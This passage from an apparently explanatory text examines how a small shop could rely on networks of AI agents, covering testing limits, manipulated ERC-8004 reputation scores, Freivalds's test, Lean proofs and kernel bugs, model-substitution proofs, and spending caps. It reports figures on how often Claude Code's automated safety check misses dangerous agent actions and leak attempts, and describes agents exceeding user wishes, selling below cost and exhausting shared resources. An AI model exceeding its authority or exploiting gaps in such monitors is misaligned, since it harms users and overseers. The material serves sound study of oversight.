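### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Some systems have to fail far less often than a shop's orders. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether tests could ever show that software meets such a requirement. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, they calculate the chance that it will run for a further time t as

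t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running another year without failing, and a one in eleven chance of running ten more. To have an even chance of running a billion more hours without failing, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion. They take a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and calculate how long testers should expect to wait for its first failure. The wait is more than a million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

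Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten these times enough, because common faults tend to appear first and each later one takes longer to find. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

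Butler and Finelli describe one exception, a slow system that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could cover the expected time to failure in about 16 months. An ordering agent is slow in this sense, so its developer could run a huge number of simulated orders on a copy, but would also need a dependable way to tell whether each order was right. Littlewood and Strigini make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their earlier work. They write that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test software and the answers it treats as correct. They also deny having set one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

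A large network may need extreme reliability that a small shop can do without. If a payment network handles a billion transactions a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures every day.

### After an update or with a new supplier

The 3/n rule holds only while conditions stay the same. Suppose each of the four firms and both model providers changes its software once a quarter, all at different times. That makes 24 changes a year, about one every fifteen days, and the shop places about 430 orders between changes. If only the orders since the last change count, then even after ten years without a failure, the shop can conclude at most that the failure rate is below 0.7%.

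Many updates leave most of an agent's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the older orders would be too strict. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so nobody can say how much of the old record still applies. They also warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

A provider's history of good updates is weak evidence that the next one will be good. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for development methods that also applies here. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other information, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten good updates in a row, the eleventh therefore has about a 92% chance of being good.

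A new supplier can change the conditions even if nobody updates any software. The restocking agent's resend rule could work for years, then cause a double order with the first supplier that doesn't ignore duplicates. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use its measured reliability in one environment to work out its reliability in another.

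A dishonest supplier can also exploit the shop's faith in its record. It could fill 999 small orders perfectly and then keep the money for a large thousandth order without filling it. The rule does not apply here because the supplier chooses when to fail.

### Understanding the mechanism

Engineers can rely on a bridge without first observing a million crossings because they understand how it carries weight. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will normally hold thirty, so one heavy test covers many lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. An agent that correctly handles an order for forty cases could still mishandle one for thirty.

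Nobody understands the inner workings of a large model well enough to make up for this, but some parts of the harness are much simpler. A spending limit may take only a few lines of ordinary code, which an engineer can read and test. The owner can therefore have much better grounds for believing that no order will exceed £2,000 than for believing that forty cases is the right quantity. Proofs and certificates can provide similar grounds for believing more complicated claims.

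### The other party's incentives

Incentives can give us good reason to rely on something even when nobody understands the mechanism. Russell Hardin argued that people are trustworthy when they have an interest in keeping a relationship going. Suppose the supplier earns £30 a week from the shop and could gain £500 by charging for oil it never sends, but would lose the shop as a customer if it did. Honesty then earns the supplier more if it expects the relationship to last more than about 17 weeks.

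The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hardin's theory seems to describe reliability rather than trustworthiness, because someone can treat others well for a bad reason. Reliability is enough for the shop, since it mainly needs the oil to arrive.

Two other weaknesses matter more in an agent network. First, if an agent finds a seller in a public directory and buys from it only once, the seller has no future business to lose. Second, incentives affect the people who run the supplier, and they can correct only the faults they know about. They may dislike double orders as much as the shop does and still not know that their agent accepts them. Liability and insurance can strengthen a firm's incentive to look for such faults.

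### Reputation and the ERC-8004 registry

Reputation is supposed to help parties that have never dealt with each other. ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is an attempt to provide it for AI agents. It runs on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, and lets anyone register an agent or rate one. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the files these referred to and related payments.

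One paper sets four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it. The ratings behind it must measure the same thing on the same scale. Nobody should be able to move the score at will with a few hostile ratings. Each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than the manipulator could gain. The ERC-8004 scores met none of these conditions.

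Reviewers used the same field for marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even under the label "review", some apparently gave marks out of 5 and others out of 100. The system's built-in summary takes a plain average and accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

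A cap of 100 would prevent this attack, but an agent with ten ratings that average 85 could reach 90 with five more ratings of 100. Among agents rated on a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one such rating.

| What Xiong and colleagues measured | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
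| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. This suggests that one party was posing as many but does not prove it, because unrelated people can also share a funding source. It is harder to explain why 94% of reviewers on Base had never sent the kind of payment that the researchers would expect from a paying customer.

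Manipulation was also cheap compared with the payments agents received. The median agent on Base had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of changing its score. If a shop's agent ignored all flagged reviewers, most rated agents on Base and BNB Smart Chain would have no ratings left.

These results do not show that reputation can never work for agents. The registry was less than four months old, and its specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings. It leaves filtering reviewers to outside services, most of which did not exist yet. Xiong and colleagues also did not establish whether anyone had lost money by relying on a score. They recommend requiring proof of a real transaction, replacing the average with a median or similar measure, and making influential ratings more expensive. A seller could still pay itself through a second account to earn a rating, but large-scale fraud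 would cost more.

### An institution that vouches

Most drivers know nothing about a bridge's record or its engineers. They rely on an authority that inspects bridges and closes the unsafe ones. In Hardwig's terms, a driver has good reasons to believe that the inspectors have good reasons to believe the bridge is safe. This requires inspectors who have access to the bridge, know what to look for and are free to report bad news.

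ERC-8004 includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains. Even a good assessor could certify the supplier's agent only as it was on the day of the test. The certificate would also not cover the double order, because that results from how two firms' rules combine. The four firms have no common body that could vouch for the combination.

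An institution can also vouch for more than it knows. Littlewood and Strigini describe a standard for aircraft software whose drafters looked for a way to measure very low failure rates, concluded that no available method was good enough, and asked for good engineering practice instead. Such practice probably improves software, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was still little hard evidence of how much. A certificate for an agent would be more useful if it stated which tests the assessor ran and what failure rate they support.

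The shop will usually have several grounds for reliance. Littlewood and Strigini argue that combining different kinds of evidence increases confidence, though often only modestly. The grounds can also overlap, as when a supplier's reputation is based largely on the same orders as its track record.

If the owner has seen 3,000 orders without a problem, buys from a supplier that would lose a valued customer by cheating, and has had an engineer test the spending limit, the owner has good reason to let routine olive oil orders go through unread. That evidence does not justify letting the agent raise its own limit and send £20,000 to a seller it found that evening.

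## Checks that cost less than the work

Track records, incentives and reputation are evidence about whoever produced a result. People can sometimes do without such evidence, because checking the result itself takes much less work than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check, even if the numbers came from a lucky guess or a machine that nobody trusts.

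A check like this needs a specification, an exact statement of what a result must satisfy. Passing the check justifies relying on the result even if no one has followed the steps that led to it, so this kind of check suits agent networks well wherever a good specification exists.

### Freivalds's test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose two shops want to compare two suppliers. Shop 1 needs two cases of oil and one of vinegar, and shop 2 needs one of oil and three of vinegar. Supplier X charges £50 for oil and £40 for vinegar, while supplier Y charges £60 and £30. If matrix A holds the quantities and matrix B the prices, their product AB holds each shop's bill from each supplier:

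| | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | £140 | £150 |
| Shop 2 | £170 | £150 |

Now suppose an agent returns a table C in which shop 1's two bills are the wrong way round. A shop can test C without working out the whole table:

1. Once C is fixed, choose 0 or 1 at random for each supplier. These choices form a vector (a list of numbers), r.
2. Add together the prices of the suppliers that got a 1, which gives Br. Then work out each shop's bill at those combined prices, which gives A(Br).
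3. Add together the same suppliers' columns in C, which gives Cr, and compare the two answers.

If r is (1, 0), only supplier X counts. Shop 1's bill should be £140, but C has £150, so the test catches the error. If r is (1, 1), the combined prices are £110 for oil and £70 for vinegar. Shop 1's bill should be £290, and the two swapped figures in C also add up to £290, so the test misses the error. The test also misses it when r is (0, 0) but catches it when r is (0, 1), so it catches this error half the time.

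No wrong answer has a better than even chance of surviving a round. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that isn't zero, in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is

d × rⱼ + s,

where s is the contribution of the rest of the row. Whatever s is, the total when rⱼ is 0 differs from the total when rⱼ is 1, so at most one of them is zero. Each value of rⱼ is equally likely, so the error goes unnoticed at most half the time. After k rounds with fresh random vectors, the chance is at most 1/2ᵏ. For 20 rounds this is 1 in 1,048,576, or less than once in a million. A correct answer always passes.

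Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes 1,000³, or a billion, multiplications. One round of the test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes three million. Twenty rounds take 60 million, or 6% of the work of recomputing the answer. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, they take 0.6%.

Better ways of multiplying matrices narrow this gap but can't close it. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI found a method for multiplying n×n matrices in which the number of operations grows as n²·²⁵. It also reports that OpenAI proved in November that arithmetic circuits, which build results by operations such as addition and multiplication, cannot improve on that exponent. The number of operations in the test grows only as n².

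Freivalds's test checks that C is the product of A and B, but not that A and B are right. If the shop's agent had put forty cases into A instead of six, a correct bill for forty cases would pass every round. The test also saves no work when the task is to multiply a matrix by a vector, which is much of what a language model does as it writes. *Maverick* (2026) handles that case with a vector that is mostly zeros, plus some preparation for each matrix. The checker also needs to know the matrices, so, as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out, an auditor can't run the test on a model's secret weights (the numbers that define the model) without seeing them or receiving some further proof.

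### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, a small core program called the kernel checks every step, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the finished proof to a certificate in cryptography. A long and unreliable search for the proof is acceptable because a small trusted checker examines whatever it produces.

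In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used AI to prove VP ≠ VNP, a theorem that computer scientists had sought since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that people can compute from a square matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices both are sums of many products, and they differ only in the signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant. The theorem implies that none exist for the permanent if a program may only add and multiply ordinary numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's proof, the number of operations grows at least as fast as

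2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article about the proof of an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's proof, released less than four hours later, has about 440,000 lines. Mathematicians could rely on the theorem before any of them had read a whole proof. They still had to check that the statement in the Lean file was the theorem they cared about, because Lean's kernel only checks that the proof establishes that statement.

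The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example of a misstated theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. No proof of it would pass Lean's check, so the mistake would be discovered. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it may have a valid proof.

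Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. Reading the formal statement can also be hard work. In a recent machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines.

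Checking a theorem by machine doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two didn't correspond. The mismatch doesn't make the Lean theorem false, but anyone who wants to know whether the written argument works still has to read it.

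People can also claim too much for a theorem. The P versus NP problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explains that it doesn't settle P versus NP, partly because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers.

### When the proof checker has a bug

The kernel is a program, so it can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and an older version of nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains that the false proof depended on two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the bug report, and nanoda's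 developers were already fixing their bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Some evidence against his view emerged within days, when OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for more bugs and nanoda caught every kernel bug they found. Because those bugs came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often a second checker would matter in ordinary use.

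Lean's developers have since proved that their checker, con-leche, accepts only consistent mathematics (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The official kernel checked that proof. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

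People who rely on such a proof still have to trust the computer, the basic axioms of set theory and their own reading of the theorem. But that is far less to trust than 73,000 lines of argument, and thousands of other proofs depend on the same few things, so people would have had many chances to notice any fault in them.

### Programs that carry proofs

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, a programmer sends a program with a proof that it obeys a rule set by the recipient, such as never reading certain parts of the computer's memory. The recipient's software checks the proof against the program before running it, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the programmer. If someone changes the program on the way so that it breaks the rule, the check will fail.

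The shop could ask for a proof that its agent's harness never authorises more than £2,000 of orders in a week. Unlike a record of clean orders, the proof would cover every possible sequence of orders, including ones nobody has tried. It would not show that £2,000 is a sensible limit or that the payment company respects it, and the agent could still spend £1,900 on unwanted oil without exceeding the limit.

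Such proofs have been too expensive for most companies. Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that firms rarely use them in production, but that language models can now help write both the code and its proof. Deciding what to prove will be the hard part if proofs become cheap.

### Evidence of which model ran

A shop that pays for provider A's best model can't tell from the answers whether it got that model. The provider could save money by running a smaller model, or a less precise copy, when demand is high. *TensorCommitments* (2026) explains that this matters in a network because other systems act on a model's output as if it were fact.

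Customers have few ways to find out on their own whether a provider has substituted a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that could reliably detect a substitution by a determined provider, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many audit methods need access that customers don't have. One alternative is special hardware that signs a record of the software it is running, though the customer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider.

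Cryptography can provide evidence without requiring trust in whoever supplies it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, such as a model's weights. Proving a whole computation this way takes a lot of computation itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one system that took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a fairly small model, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds.

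Newer systems prove a random sample of the computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider commit to a model in advance and then produce proofs for randomly chosen requests. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, samples within each answer instead:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights, number formats and hidden instructions without revealing them.
2. The model answers a customer as usual, while other software records the intermediate values of its computation.
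3. The provider commits to that record. Only then does a random procedure select pieces of the computation.
4. The provider proves that those pieces fit the committed model, and the customer's software checks the proof.

Producing the proof takes 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a very small model, and checking it takes about a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor.

In its default form, the proof certifies that less than half of the computing work falls outside the permitted rounding error, and that less than half of the generated text breaks the model's rule for choosing words. These limits are tight enough to catch a provider that swapped in a cheaper model, because nearly every piece would then be wrong. Song's method checks 105 pieces from each of three groups. If half the pieces in a group were bad, the chance of missing them all would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A single proof doesn't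 need a chance that small, but the design allows for a dishonest provider that tries again an enormous number of times. Lowering the limits from half to a tenth would mean checking 2,073 pieces instead of 315, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

Random sampling is an efficient way to detect model substitution because the fault occurs often within each answer, unlike a harmful message that appears once in 100,000 messages.

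Song explicitly does not cover whether the information a model's tools return is true. If the stock record is wrong, the shop could receive flawless evidence that the right model, with the right instructions, ordered forty cases, even though the order may be a mistake.

### Combining guarantees

A certificate for one agent covers only part of an order. Assume-guarantee reasoning can cover the whole order by combining guarantees about each agent's output that hold when its inputs meet stated requirements. For example, one agent's output might meet G₁ whenever its input meets A₁, and the output of the next agent, which takes that output as its input, might meet G₂ whenever its input meets A₂. If G₁ implies A₂, then A₁ alone is enough to guarantee G₂.

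The olive oil order might have these promises:

| Agent | Condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Restocking agent | The stock record shows true stock and sales | It orders at most four weeks' sales, gives each new order a new number, and keeps that number if it resends the order |
| Sales agent | Each number stands for one intended order | It makes one booking and one payment request per number, for the quantity ordered |
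| Carrier's agent | The lorry schedule is correct | It confirms the date on which the lorry is due |
| Payment agent | Each request carries its order's number | It pays once per number and never more than £2,000 |

A person can tell without reading the fourteen steps that if all four agents keep their promises, and the stock record and lorry schedule are right, the shop gets at most four weeks' supply, knows when it is due, and pays for it once.

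The exercise would also have exposed the double order before it happened. The sales agent assumed that every message was a new order, but the restocking agent's rules did not guarantee that.

The guarantee fails if one of the outside conditions is false. Suppose a faulty scanner records forty sales of olive oil last month when the shop sold six. The restocking agent orders forty cases, the supplier sends them, and the payment company pays for them once. Every agent has kept its promise, but none of the promises covered the accuracy of the stock record, so somebody has to compare it with the shelves from time to time.

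Promises can also depend on each other in a circle. If the supplier promises to send the oil once the shop has paid, and the shop promises to pay once the oil has arrived, both can keep their word forever without anything happening. One of them has to go first, or a third party has to hold the money.

Whoever gives an instruction may lack the authority to give it, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when Claude Code delegates part of a job to another agent, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handoff, when software can still compare it with what the user asked for. This is harder between firms because a supplier, for example, can't see what a shop's owner asked for.

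Most promises about AI agents will hold only some of the time. Suppose the promise about each of the four agents holds for 99% of the orders that meet its condition. All four promises then hold for at least 96% of orders, because the failures add up to at most 4%. This is true even if the agents tend to fail together, so it doesn't require the assumption of independence that makes backups so hard to assess. But the 99% has to hold for the orders these firms send one another, not just for a developer's test set.

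The strongest guarantees come from the harness, which can block any order above four weeks' sales, whatever the model requests. But an agent that never ordered anything would also meet every guarantee in the table.

### Tasks without an adequate specification

The shop could rule out the agent that orders nothing by requiring that the shelf never be empty. The shop might be unable to meet that requirement if a supplier runs out, so the requirement would need an exception that defines a reasonable effort to find another supplier. The owner knows roughly what a good order is but may be unable to write it down exactly.

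Many tasks that people give to agents have requirements that no formula captures well enough for a program to check. For example, a summary of a contract should include everything important to the reader, and a reply to an angry customer should be fair. The lack of such a formula is the main limit on checking work with less effort than doing it, and it has little to do with computing power.

Writing the specification can also take more work than doing the task. The Xena Project blog describes an attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem, in Lean. The statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Mathematicians will do that much work for a theorem that many people will use, but a shop won't do it for an order of olive oil.

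When AI translates an ordinary request into an exact specification, somebody who knows what was intended has to confirm the translation. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is already impossible in general. Their result rules out a method that works on every text, but it doesn't prevent a person and a model from agreeing on what a particular sentence means.

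A partial specification is often useful. Software can check that an order's bill adds up, that the delivery address exists and that the quantity is below a limit, even if it can't determine whether the order was wise. These checks would catch many of the expensive mistakes in trade between firms, where much of the work involves quantities, dates and payments. They also leave fewer things that need judgement, and firms increasingly use another AI model for those.

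### How often AI reviewers miss something

An AI reviewer is a model that judges another model's work. It can assess a summary or a proposed action without an exact specification. Unlike Freivalds's test, it has no guaranteed limit on its error rate, which can only be learned by measuring it.

Anthropic has published several measurements of the automated check in Claude Code, which decides whether the agent's riskier actions can go ahead without the user's approval. They come from different tests and different versions of the check:

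| Test | Number of cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by Claude in real sessions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks devised with Apollo Research, before and after improvements | Not given | 12%, then 7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because those actions came from real work. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. This is another case of the specification problem, since users rarely spell out everything they would allow.

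The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Dangerous actions are rare, so even this low rate would make most blocks false alarms. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the check would stop about 40 harmless actions for every 10,000, and slightly less than one dangerous one. A person reviewing every block would see nearly fifty false alarms for each real one, and would probably start approving blocked actions by habit. Claude Code therefore first tells the agent to find a safer way, and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

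None of these figures is the miss rate in everyday use, because nobody knows how many dangerous actions go unnoticed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. A model graded the harm, so the comparison relies on another AI reviewer.

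### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer isn't reliable enough, a firm can use three and follow the majority. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If the three reviewers always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the firm pays for three reviews that are no more accurate than one. Real models' errors are partly correlated, so their majority error rate falls between this and the rate for independent reviewers.

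A firm could also block an action whenever any of the three reviewers objects. If the reviewers err independently, one dangerous action in a thousand would get through. But if each also objects to 10% of harmless actions, the firm would block 27% of those. The better rule depends on whether a missed danger or a needless delay does more harm.

The study of paid testers shows how little a second reviewer can add. The automated check alone blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the automated check's. A more careful person might add much more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

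A reviewer is more useful if it doesn't start from the agent's account. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. In the company's tests, including the explanations and the tools' results made the check worse at recognising actions that went too far. The drawback is that the check sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. A check of this kind would show that an agent had ordered forty cases, but not whether the number came from the stock record or was made up.

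### Who checks the reviewer?

When one AI model reviews another's work, people can measure the reviewer's reliability without judging every decision it makes, so they don't need an endless series of models, each checking the one before.

The shop could plant errors in the orders the reviewer checks, as it could with its staff, and count how many get through. It doesn't need a better reviewer to do this, because it already knows where the errors are. If the reviewer catches all of 300 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1%. A person should also read a random sample of the orders the reviewer approved, because real errors may not resemble planted ones.

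Where a specification exists, an exact check can replace the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer might be persuaded that a £20,000 order is reasonable, but a spending limit in ordinary code would still block it. An engineer can prove that the limit works and verify the proof with a proof checker, a small program that thousands of people use and try to break. The chain of checking ends with that program, which could still contain errors.

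For questions of judgement, checking ends with a measured error rate and a person's decision about whether that rate is low enough. If a shop has 200 orders a week, 1% of them are bad, and the reviewer misses 10% of the bad ones, about one bad order gets through every five weeks. Whether the shop can accept that depends on how much damage one bad order can do.

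## Limiting damage and deciding who answers for it

The shop can limit the damage from a bad order even if nobody spots it in time. Similarly, a manager who gives a new employee £50 in petty cash risks losing only £50. On this view, people can rely on an unchecked agent network if its errors stay small and reversible, and someone has to answer for them.

In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and had lost money by the end of the month. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. People could tell in advance that a vending machine's losses would be affordable without predicting the specific mistakes. But many small mistakes can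 add up, so limiting the damage from each one is not enough.

### Caps, rate limits and permissions

A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend, and a rate limit controls how often it can act. Narrow permissions restrict what it can do, for example to buying listed products from listed suppliers.

Suppose olive oil costs £50 a case, so that forty cases cost £2,000, and the shop makes this the most that any order can cost. The agent must also wait at least 12 minutes between orders, which still leaves plenty of time for the usual 200 a week. One evening at ten, a fault makes it place the largest order it can, as often as it can. If someone stops it after T minutes, the shop can lose at most

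£2,000 × (1 + T/12),

with T/12 rounded down. The 1 is for the first order, which goes out before anything can stop it. The last column of the table adds a second cap, of £3,000 in any 24 hours.

| What stops the agent | Orders placed without the second cap | Largest loss without it | Largest loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic halt after 30 minutes | 3 | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| The owner, at seven the next morning | 46 | £92,000 | £3,000 |
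| The owner, after 60 hours away | 301 | £602,000 | £9,000 |

On its own, the cap on each order would allow a loss of £92,000 overnight. The second cap prevents most of that loss. Its wording matters because a cap on each calendar day would let a fault that ran past midnight use two days' allowance and cost £6,000.

These are worst cases, and the real loss would usually be smaller because the shop could sell some of the oil or return it. But a spending cap doesn't limit harms that involve no spending, such as a leak of customers' details or an order the agent fails to place.

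The cap can also disrupt ordinary business. If an average order costs £60, the shop spends about £1,700 a day, well below the £3,000 cap. In the week before Christmas, spending might reach the cap, and the agent would stop ordering when the shop most needed stock. The owner could raise the cap for that week, but would have to remember to lower it again.

A cap works only if the agent follows its latest version. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began, several days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The software should check the limit again before it makes the purchase.

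Permissions affect both how large a mistake can be and whether anyone can undo it. The shop may be able to return £3,000 of unwanted oil to its usual supplier, but might never recover £3,000 paid to a stranger. Permissions should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. The sales agent needs authority to request one payment for one order, not general access to the shop's account. Otherwise, an agent without permission to do something may ask an agent that has it, and the second agent may assume the request is legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

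### Delays and automatic halts

A delay before an irreversible act gives people time to stop it. If the shop held every order for twelve hours, the supplier wouldn't act on an order placed at 10 p.m. until 10 a.m. the next day, and an owner who checked the orders at 7 a.m. could cancel it.

The delay would cost little for goods that keep. The shop spends about £12,000 a week, so it would need roughly £860 of extra stock to cover half a day. If it borrowed that money at 8%, the delay would cost about £70 a year. The delay could cost far more for bread and milk, which don't keep. If it left the shop short ten times a week, and each shortage cost it £15 in profit, the total would be £7,800 a year.

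The shop could avoid most of this by holding only orders above £500. The forty-case order would still wait for the owner, while bread would arrive on time. A faulty agent could place six £500 orders without triggering the delay, but it would then reach the £3,000 cap.

The delay also hurts the supplier, which has to reserve forty cases that the shop may cancel and might turn away another customer. If the supplier, the carrier and the payment company each added a twelve-hour hold, one after another, the order would take a day and a half longer.

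An automatic halt stops an agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this works only for events somebody has anticipated. A spending limit of £1,000 an hour would stop an agent that buys too much too quickly, but not one that buys the wrong oil at the normal pace. They raise a similar problem with rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier safe state. The shop can restore its agent's memory to Monday's version, but that won't recall a lorry that left on Tuesday.

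### Small limits can add up to a large loss

If 10,000 shops each cap their losses at £3,000 a day, together they can still lose £30 million in a day. Such a loss is very unlikely if their agents fail independently, but one bad update to a model they all use could cause it. A supplier could face a similar problem if a thousand shops each placed a permitted order for forty cases on the same evening.

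Agents can also exhaust a shared resource even when each keeps to its own task. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent gets more done by using the allowance freely, so it runs out early and every agent stalls, including those that used little. They also cite simulations in which groups of language models managed a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. These simulations show a tendency but don't predict what would happen in a real market.

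A company can limit how much of a shared resource its own agents use in total. When several companies share the resource, one that restrains its agents may just leave more for its rivals, so someone with authority over all of them has to set quotas or charge for use.

Reid and colleagues imagine thousands of shoppers' agents that switch to the cheapest energy company, which raises its price in response, so the agents all switch again. The researchers suggest compulsory delays to slow the cycle and give people time to respond. But if agents choose using old prices, they may all move to a company that is no longer the cheapest, and the cycle could continue at a slower pace.

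### Sandbox economies

A more ambitious way to contain damage is to separate the agents' whole economy from the human one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy", named after the enclosed environments in which programmers test software, for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade. It classifies these economies by whether people planned them or they arose spontaneously, and by their permeability, meaning how easily events inside and outside can affect each other.

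| | Mostly sealed | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
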